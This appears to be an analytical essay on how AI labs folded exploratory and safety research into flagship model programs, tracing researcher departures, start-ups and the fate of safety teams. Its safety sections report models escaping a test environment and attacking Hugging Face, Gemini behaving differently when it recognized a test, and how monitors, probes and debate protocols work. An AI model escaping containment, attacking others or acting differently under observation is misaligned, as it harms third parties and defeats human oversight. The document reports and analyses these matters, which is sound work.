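A firm could be doing all of these at once. The records would also miss work that researchers never wrote up, so a firm would also have to release lists of its projects, with the number of people and the amount of compute assigned to each. Patent applications could fill part of the gap, since patent offices usually publish them after 18 months, but companies don't patent everything and have little reason to patent an unpromising idea.

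Even then, a project list would need to record who proposed each project, because a lab might study as many subjects as before while the head of the main model chose all of them. Google and Meta could release this information only as yearly totals by broad subject, which would give away no technical secrets, but neither appears to have done so.

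## Who left, and where their research went

Google and Meta don't publish lists of the projects they close, but outsiders can often see where researchers go, because many make their new jobs public. In August 2026, Zeki Data, the company that counted AlphaFold's departed authors, used public information to track 20,900 people at ten AI companies. The analysis covered research scientists, machine learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives or interns. It may therefore miss some of the senior people whose exits made the news, as well as anyone who changed jobs quietly.

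### Arrivals and departures at Google DeepMind

In the second quarter of 2023, just after the merger, about 12 people joined Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff for each one who left, according to Zeki's figures in Nolan. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two.

| Company | People who joined for each one who left | Period | Share of Google DeepMind's leavers it took in the year to August 2026 |
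|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | – |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 25% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google DeepMind. Its rivals' ratios cover all of 2025, while its own covers part of one quarter, in a summer when unusually prominent researchers left. Its starting point may also be too high if Zeki counted Google Brain's researchers as new arrivals when the labs merged.

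The ratio also tends to fall as a lab grows. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people loses 5% of its staff a year and hires 600 people, or 12 for each one it loses. If the lab doubles in size while its departure rate and yearly hiring stay the same, the ratio drops to 6 to 1, although nobody has become more likely to leave. Google DeepMind's technical staff grew by about 27% a year, enough to double in three years. Growth could therefore explain a fall from 12 to 6, but a fall to 2 means the lab hired fewer people, a larger share of its staff left, or both.

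Google disputes that there has been an exodus. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accept. Google and Zeki could both be right. Zeki's ratio can fall while attrition falls if hiring falls faster, and Google's figures end before Jeff Dean and his colleagues left in August.

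Zeki also compared the skills of people who joined and left the lab over 12 months. Of those who left, 19.2% specialized in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. The lab's expertise shifted toward robotics and machine learning for science. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if Gemini had simply driven out scientists.

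The lab probably gained language-model specialists overall, while losing some of its most experienced ones. Zeki called the difference in language models a net loss, but the percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell. At two arrivals per departure, every 100 people who left would include about 19 of these specialists, and the 200 who arrived would include about 31. The experienced specialists who left include Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini and whom new graduates could not quickly replace. He went to OpenAI in June 2026.

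The gain in robotics and science shows that the lab was still adding people in fields other than language models three years after the merger. It doesn't prove that the lab protected exploratory research either, because the lab's robots run on Gemini and a newly hired biologist may work on a problem that a manager chose.

### Yann LeCun and world models

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. By then he reported to Alexandr Wang, had considered resigning over the new publication review, and had seen Meta cut jobs at FAIR. He attributed his departure to his continuing scientific doubts about language models, and thought Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by them (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris to continue research he had pursued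 at FAIR and New York University.

AMI Labs builds world models, an idea LeCun explains in a published conversation with Google's James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). Given the present state of the world and a possible action, a world model predicts the state that would follow. A robot with a good world model could use it to try out many sequences of actions and choose one that reaches its goal before moving.

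Training such a model on video is hard. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a video are unpredictable anyway. LeCun's approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts compact descriptions of frames instead of the frames themselves. One neural network produces the descriptions, and another predicts the next one. For a falling cup, the description might keep the cup's position and speed but drop the reflections on its surface. The main difficulty is that the first network can give every frame the same description, which is easy to predict but useless.

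In March 2026, AMI raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, a start-up's first major funding, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)). It had sought about €500 million. Meta planned to partner with AMI but not to invest in it. LeCun suggested that his former employer might become one of AMI's first customers, in which case Meta could be buying the results of research it had once funded directly.

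LeCun has continued to publish. He co-wrote *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a JEPA world model that learns directly from images. *UniJEPA* (2026) presents a rival design and compares it with LeWorldModel and an earlier model, DINO-WM. In that comparison, LeWorldModel succeeded at 68.9% of planning tasks, while DINO-WM succeeded at 74.6% but took four times as long to plan. UniJEPA did better than DINO-WM and was nearly as fast as LeWorldModel.

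According to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in October reporting that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. These results support LeCun's case that some problems need a different method rather than a larger model, but they don't yet show that world models are useful outside the laboratory. Because LeCun also collaborates with academics, it is hard to know how much of the research AMI paid for.

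### David Silver and reinforcement learning

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Investors put $1.1 billion into its seed round and valued it at $5.1 billion.

Silver is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and can discover things that no person has written down, as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo always found out whether it had won, and a computer can also check a mathematical proof or test whether a program works, but most other answers, as LeCun points out, need a person to judge them. Silver's approach will be much more valuable if machines can also learn from results that are harder to check. The investment so far reflects confidence in Silver, not a scientific result.

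Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, and Misha Laskin left in 2024 to found Reflection AI, which builds openly available models. In the Bloomberg report carried by The Star, Antonoglou said he left because he thought, while helping to build Gemini, that Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He and Laskin believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier and weren't sure Google would pursue it. Silver's reasons for leaving may have been different.

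Reinforcement learning soon became a standard part of training language models at Google and elsewhere. Google lost people who had seen the method's importance early, but it kept working on it. By the time Silver left, he was relying on an approach that every large lab used, though he may well intend to take it much further than they do.

### Jeff Dean and automated research

Dean left in August 2026 with three longtime colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Their company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate the research cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, evaluating the result and trying again. It is starting with machine learning so the founders can be their own first customers, according to Jacobs and Dean.

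Dean had been Google's chief scientist and had more influence there than almost any other researcher. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company he could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. According to GeekWire, Dean also said the idea had come together only in recent weeks, so he probably didn't leave because of a long dispute over a blocked project.

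On December 2, Discovery Loop announced that it had raised $1.2 billion. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that its 43 employees had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents tried to improve the company's models and infrastructure. He put productivity per person at at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he didn't name. The number of loops doesn't measure how much the agents have discovered. The company has shared some early results with a small group of companies.

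Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power for at least the first year. Sundar Pichai told staff that the two companies would also work together on machine learning software (Pichai and Hassabis). Google was still pursuing this subject itself, through AlphaEvolve and Sergey Brin's reported push for self-improving AI. Alphabet's venture capital arm also helped lead a $650 million investment in another company with the same aim (GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*). Through these investments, Alphabet can profit from research outside Google DeepMind without managing it or having to justify its budget against Gemini's.

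### Why people left

Andrew Dai, a former researcher in Google's AI lab, is the clearest case of someone leaving to pursue a blocked idea. In the summer of 2025, he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could identify the leader. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found Elorian, a start-up working on the problem. Tom McGrath, who had left in 2023, told Bloomberg that some researchers at top labs worked on language models reluctantly, because refusing could leave them without chips.

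However, 60% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, where research isn't obviously freer because all three companies concentrate on their own main models. Meta hired about a fifth of the leavers in the same year that it cut jobs at FAIR. A few people may have found more scope at these companies for a particular interest, as John Jumper perhaps did at Anthropic.

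Pay explains these destinations better. Nolan's sources said that rivals were offering large sums of cash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares before going public. Money may have mattered to the founders too, since even a small stake in a company worth $5.1 billion is a fortune. Whether someone joined a rival or started a company therefore doesn't show whether they wanted money or freedom.

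Frustration that Google was falling behind probably explains some of the exits in 2026. One employee told Axios, "We're behind." This frustration could affect even someone with plenty of compute and authority, such as Shazeer. It is a weaker explanation for earlier departures, including Antonoglou's in 2024. If it was the main cause in 2026, fewer people should leave now that Gemini 4 has brought Google close to its rivals again.

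Employees also spoke of burnout, which some blamed on the strain of always being a step behind and others on an agreement Google made in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its technology. Axios' sources said the agreement often came up in exit interviews, and several employees, including a research scientist, said publicly that they had resigned over it. Google denied that the agreement was driving people out in large numbers. The agreement has little to do with the merging of research labs.

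For most people who left, pay and the chance to join a company that was winning probably mattered more than freedom to choose their own problems. Consolidation may still have contributed, because a slump in one model is more discouraging when most of a lab's work depends on it. For those whose ideas didn't fit Gemini, access to compute seems to have been decisive. They matter most to exploratory research, but they are a small share of the departures.

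### Can start-ups replace the old labs?

Start-ups can give researchers more control over compute. Google kept a pool of chips for individual researchers, but Dai said it shrank whenever the company trained a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, and some people never resumed their work. A start-up that has paid for a year of compute doesn't face that risk. Anna Goldie, who co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, said she had obtained about as much compute outside Google as the company offered her to stay, without having to ask "10 layers above me for permission".

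These founders have companies to promote, and founders who couldn't get enough chips are less likely to appear in such articles. Even the best-funded start-ups have far less compute than Google. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, AMI's entire $1.03 billion would rent roughly 20,000 of them for three years, with nothing left for salaries. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025. LeCun can do a great deal with 20,000 chips, especially if small models are enough, but a researcher whose idea proves useful only at the largest scale would still need a company like Google.

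Some investors have so far been willing to wait for returns. AMI raised its money with no product, no revenue and no near-term prospect of either (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*), and Discovery Loop's commercial plans are undefined (*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, 2026). Both companies are less than a year old, so nobody knows how their investors will react to several years without results. A project at Google may have to justify its use of chips every few months, while a start-up may go two or three years before it has to raise money again. If it can't raise more then, everyone loses their job, whereas a Google researcher whose project ends can usually join another team.

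The pressure to find customers is already shaping the work. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to have something usable in a product within about a year (Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*). Nabla, the medical software company LeBrun founded, will get early access to AMI's technology. Dai has said that Elorian's models could serve architecture, car making and robotics. Both companies can still do long-term research, but they have a reason to prefer problems that customers already have, whereas advertising funded research at Google and Meta whether or not anyone found a use for it.

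Start-ups also have reasons both to share their work and to keep it secret. AMI plans to publish research and release open-source tools while licensing its products, and LeCun's papers are consistent with that plan. UniJEPA could compare its design with his because he and his colleagues had described theirs. But AMI has said little about what it intends to sell. Its vice-president Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies don't know exactly what those companies are building, and Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that the secrecy is meant to keep competitors from copying them. A young company with one valuable idea has more to lose from publishing it than Google did when it published the transformer.

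The best argument for start-ups is that they make independent bets. LeCun rejects the assumption that language models lead to human-level intelligence, and he now has a billion dollars to act on that view without persuading Wang or anyone else at Meta. His company may have a sound alternative if the large labs are wrong. But investors can also fund the same idea many times over. Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence both depend on AI being able to do much of the work of AI research, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also pursuing.

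A start-up also doesn't recreate the freedom that ordinary researchers had at FAIR or Google Brain, where they could pursue subjects that the head of the lab cared little about. LeCun has regained the freedom he had when he organized FAIR, but people who join AMI come to work on his world models. Start-ups seem better at preserving particular research programs than ordinary researchers' freedom to choose their subjects, although a founder can choose to give employees that freedom.

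Few researchers can raise as much money as LeCun, Silver and Dean, who raised $3.3 billion between them. Two former DeepMind researchers who had worked on AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve raised $5 million for Hiverge, which designs algorithms for businesses (Fortune, 2025). Unreasonable Labs, whose co-founder Yuan Cao also came from Google DeepMind, raised $13.5 million for a new approach to scientific discovery, The Information reported. Silver and Dean earned investors' trust through work that DeepMind and Google had paid for over many years. A young scientist with an equally good idea has no such record, but could once have started building one at Google Brain with a few chips.

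## What happened to safety research

Safety research covers making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and preventing misuse. Much of this work requires access to the newest models before their release, which a researcher gives up by moving to a start-up. Firms therefore had a better reason to bring safety researchers into their flagship model programs than to bring in biologists. But the move put safety researchers under managers whose main job is to ship models.

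### Access and control

A safety team inside the program can examine a model during training, when problems are easier to fix, and take part in the decision to release it. If this access matters most, safety methods should appear in released models, safety teams should grow with the program, and firms should sometimes hold a model back because of what the teams find.

Moving a safety team into a flagship model program also gives control over its projects, compute and papers to people who have to meet a launch date. If that control matters most, we would expect work that doesn't help the next release to lose people and chips. We would also expect safety reports to come out late when a launch is rushed, and researchers to struggle to publish papers about the model's weaknesses.

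An example with invented numbers shows why it might matter who the safety team reports to. Suppose a final round of tests would delay a launch by two weeks, which would cost the firm 10 units. The tests have a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw that would otherwise cost the firm 100 units and everyone else 1,000. Counting only the firm's losses, the tests save 0.05 × 100 = 5 units on average, less than the delay costs. Counting everyone's losses, they save 0.05 × 1,100 = 55. A manager judged on the firm's results would therefore skip tests that a manager judged on safety would insist on. But a separate safety team changes the decision only if somebody above both managers takes its side, and that person is usually the chief executive, who also has to consider the firm's losses.

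Safety researchers would spend more time on current models under either mechanism, so that shift alone can't show which mechanism is stronger. Better evidence would be what happened to research that no current model needed, and whether safety concerns ever stopped a launch.

### Google's alignment team turns to Gemini

When Pichai moved Google's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in 2024, he made the access argument in his memo. He expected the move to strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He didn't say how many people were moving or whether they could delay a launch.

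More is known about the AGI Safety and Alignment team, Google DeepMind's main group working on technical ways to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled in less than two years (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). It was still small in 2024, with 30 to 50 people depending on whom one counts, which implies about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Under the control argument, one would not expect a team with no product to grow this fast while Google was rushing to catch up with ChatGPT.

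In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment team focused on longer-term problems, such as how people could supervise a system more capable than they are, while Gemini Safety, a group it worked alongside, trained current models to behave safely. The AGI Safety and Alignment team also studied what happens inside neural networks, a field called interpretability, and tested models for dangerous abilities.

By 2026 the team's work was much more closely tied to Gemini. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team now focused more on "landing things in production". It had previously avoided working on Gemini's current priorities because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. One part of the team, Deep Alignment, now chose projects that it expected to remain useful for later systems and worked with Gemini's developers to put them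 into practice.

The control argument predicts this change, but Shah and Farquhar gave scientific reasons for it. They thought current models were probably similar to the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress on current models should carry over. They also thought early choices might affect how safe later models were. And if AI soon began to drive its own development, the models that needed aligning would be the next few versions of Gemini.

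In 2024 the interpretability researchers were concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. They tried the tool on a range of practical tasks and got mostly negative results, so they put most of their effort elsewhere. Shah, who leads the whole team, has an interest in presenting the new direction as the team's own choice, but those results would be a good reason to change direction under any management.

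The team also kept some research with no obvious use in the next Gemini. One example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't find the flaw. The team published a version in which the opponent instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater then has to identify a wrong estimate, which it can't do because its own argument is too confusing. The team was also running debate experiments that it had yet to publish.

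Shah and Farquhar listed dozens of results and said the team had advised more than 70 outside projects in two years. They did not give a headcount, so it is unclear whether the team kept growing after 2024 or how many of its members still worked on long-horizon problems.

### Security papers and a late safety report

Nicholas Carlini's trouble getting security papers approved at Google DeepMind supports the control argument more directly. Carlini said the merger was the most important change since he joined Google Brain in 2018, because he no longer believed DeepMind's leaders supported this kind of research. He thought scientists should publish flaws in AI systems by default, and without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

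Carlini considered applying to universities and starting a security nonprofit, where he would have had more control over his papers. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before their release. He objected to DeepMind's control over his work but valued access to frontier models enough to join another company built around one family of them. As he understood it, Anthropic kept its product methods private but published safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. If he was right, a firm can offer both access and freedom to publish. He admitted he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances.

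Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind reported that the company's own model, Gemini, sometimes behaved worse when it recognized that it was being tested, because it treated the exercise as a test of strategy. The lab's rules evidently don't block every embarrassing paper, and a finding like this is less useful to an attacker than a working method of breaking into a model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the report companies usually publish with a major release to describe the model's limitations and the safety tests they ran. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for its most powerful models, and it made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the card was still missing on April 9. A spokesperson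 had been calling it "forthcoming" for a week. Google did not say whether it had given the model to the British or American government's safety institute for testing. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

Google said it had tested the model before releasing it. If so, the safety staff had the access they needed, but Google released the model without waiting for their report. That fits the control argument, though the merger may have had little to do with it. OpenAI had recently published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the pressure all these companies were under to be first.

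### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on large amounts of compute. They expected existing methods to fail because those methods depend on people judging a model's answers, which people can't do reliably when the model is much smarter than they are.

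OpenAI's Superalignment team did long-term research that ChatGPT did not need. OpenAI made an unusually specific commitment of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The team was OpenAI's main effort on this, but the company expected other teams to contribute.

OpenAI could have kept its promise and still used almost all its compute for other things, because the promise covered only 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would buy later. To use invented numbers, if the company had secured 100 units of chip time by then, the research was due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and its use then quadrupled each year, roughly as fast as its stock of computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, the research would get 5% of the compute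 used in the first year, 1.3% in the second and 0.3% in the third.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team who said the team never received anything close to 20%. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

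In practice, the Superalignment team got its compute from a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between revisions, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The same executives were responsible for OpenAI's other models, so they had other uses for the chips the team wanted.

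The team still did some of its planned research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a more intelligent machine. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Office politics may also have hurt the team. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems then got worse because nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team depended on one powerful supporter, much as Google's exploratory researchers later depended on Dean and Vinyals.

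Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing and learning from real systems more than theories about how to control future ones.

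More departures followed. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that the number of staff there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He made the estimate after leaving, and it depends on which jobs count as long-term safety, but it is consistent with the list of people who resigned, which included the co-founder John Schulman.

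### More teams disbanded

OpenAI also closed or split up several other teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

| Team | Purpose | What OpenAI did | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | Disbanded it in May 2024 | About 25 reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence | Disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | No public count |
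| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | Disbanded it in early 2026 | Seven reassigned |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Split it by subject in July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies disbanding it | No reported job losses |

OpenAI's closure of Mission Alignment probably mattered less than its closure of Superalignment, a large technical research team. Although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, the team had only seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and was created to promote the company's mission.

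In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Chen wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics said that a team inside the research organization has less independence and would find it harder to delay a product. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left as part of the change.

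Several other people in related jobs left that summer, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, resigned a few days before the news of Heidecke's exit. OpenAI was also replacing commercial executives before a planned stock market listing, so some of these exits may not have been over safety.

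The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web that this was wrong (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different people were responsible for different risks. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI, which is closer to long-horizon research than assessing the next model is.

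Splitting up safety work could make it more effective, since a biologist working beside the people who build a model may get a problem fixed. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten. But with no single team looking at all the risks together, somebody else has to notice when several moderate risks add up to a serious one.

### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI still had a separate team for catastrophic risks, called Preparedness, when it suffered its most serious known safety failure. For months, models the company was evaluating escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every experiment in which models used tools.

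OpenAI's response to the attack is the clearest case of a firm slowing its flagship program because of danger. After the attack, OpenAI also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause the same day.

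OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

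That figure is comparable to the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised Superalignment three years earlier, in 2023, but it is for monitoring, which protects some of the systems OpenAI is training or using now. Superalignment was supposed to find methods for systems that didn't yet exist.

The pause supports the access argument, because people with a say in research stopped valuable training. But it came only after the models had attacked another company. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the July reorganization played a part. By the end of September, independent testers were comparing other companies' models with GPT-6 Astra, so the slowdown did not keep Astra off the market for long.

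David Robinson thought such responses came too late. In early October 2026 he announced that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and called for the kind of rigor used in nuclear plants. He repeated his charge that the company's "culture is broken" in an interview for Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

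Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

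In 2024, Altman and Brockman had defended learning from real systems, and some problems may be impossible to find in advance. Their approach works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from. Robinson argued that nobody can count on failures staying that small as models improve, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him a good example. His criticism is hard to dismiss because he had spent years on the release-related safety work that OpenAI said it valued, not on a theoretical project that lost its chips.

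### Meta puts safety under product managers

Meta moved its safety staff toward products earlier than OpenAI did. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, sending most members to GenAI, the product group that took over Llama, and others to an AI infrastructure team. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI, but little is publicly known about what they did after the move.

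In 2026 Meta tried again with outsiders, putting Dawn Song and another founder of the security start-up Virtue AI under its head of products. Security specialists can do the most good before a release, so access should have been especially useful here. But Meta let the group go within about three months, citing clashing work styles.

A disagreement between a product organization and its security specialists would fit the control argument, but so would an ordinary failed acquisition. Neither side has said what they disagreed about. Three months was too short for the group to have much effect on Meta's models.

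### A resignation over the Pentagon

Some safety researchers left for reasons other than how their firm organized its research. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. According to Nolan, he had argued against the agreement inside the company for months and tried to get Jeff Dean's support.

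Consolidation doesn't explain which companies signed, although a more independent DeepMind might have refused to take part. Google as a whole had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic, which is organized around a single family of models, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner's case shows how little influence a safety researcher may have over the use of a model, even with a sympathetic hearing inside the lab.

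The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between these dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Counting all these departures together would overstate how many people left because they lost compute or independence.

### Which safety work grew

Work tied to current models has grown. The Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for dangerous abilities, began largely as a project of Shah's small team, but by 2026 people in many parts of Google were working on it. It sets out levels of ability, in hacking for example, at which Google should add safeguards. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the first version contained no firm commitments. Later versions described the expected safeguards in more detail and added the danger that a model might pursue goals its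 developers did not intend.

It is much harder to say what happened to long-horizon alignment research. OpenAI lost its largest team dedicated to it, although some of those researchers may have continued the work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no figures for staff or compute. At Google, the team that did this research grew quickly until at least 2024 and then moved toward Gemini. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, but the estimate doesn't separate long-term work from testing.

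Consolidation is only one possible reason for the shift. In 2023 no model could have carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so there was less to test and monitor. By 2026 a responsible company would have needed many more people working on current models even if its safety team had been completely independent. The control argument explains the loss of Superalignment's compute better than it explains the growth of monitoring.

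The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives a rough comparison of the firms. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded them using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, based on public information and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta's grade was in the D range. No company got higher than a D on preparing for existential risks.

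OpenAI ranked near the top of the index after disbanding two of its long-term teams, so a company can lose that kind of research and still get a good grade. Companies that publish a lot about their safety practices score higher, and the grades predate the upheavals of 2026. Each grade also covers a whole company at a single point in time, so the grades are poor evidence about the effects of a reorganization.

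### Does embedded safety work reach products?

Researchers inside flagship programs have done work that an independent laboratory could not easily have done. Shah's interpretability researchers developed probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and helped Google build them into Gemini. A university group could have invented a probe but not installed it, because installation required changes to many parts of the system that serves the model. The team also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents inside the company.

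In an interview described by Wiblin, Shah argued that putting safety work into practice amid a frontier company's competing demands is harder than deciding what work to do. If he is right, an adequate method that engineers use may do more good than a brilliant one from an isolated lab.

His argument is strongest for safeguards that are easy for the program to adopt. Probes take little enough computation to run on a busy product and help Google avoid embarrassing misuse, so Gemini's managers have their own reasons to accept them. The managers have less reason to accept a finding that a model should not be released at all. OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, but under exceptional pressure. Google has not publicly named a Gemini model that its safety staff stopped, and the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro that year were due to disappointing performance, according to the available accounts.

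## What earlier corporate laboratories show

Google merged its labs less than four years ago, and we can't observe what would have happened if it had kept them apart. Economists have followed thousands of older companies for decades, counting their papers and patents and estimating how much investors valued their science. Some of these companies shifted famous laboratories toward product work, as Google and Meta have done.

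### Companies kept inventing but did less science

*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) reports that in the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more articles in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than researchers at MIT and Caltech combined. The company's scientific articles fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its yearly patents more than doubled. In 2016 DuPont merged its central research organization with its engineering division.

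Many other firms did the same. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) studied 4,608 publicly traded American firms between 1980 and 2006, all of which spent money on research and development (R&D) and had at least one patent. They matched these firms to about 452,000 scientific articles that the firms' employees wrote or co-wrote. They treated articles as a sign of research and patents as a sign of development.

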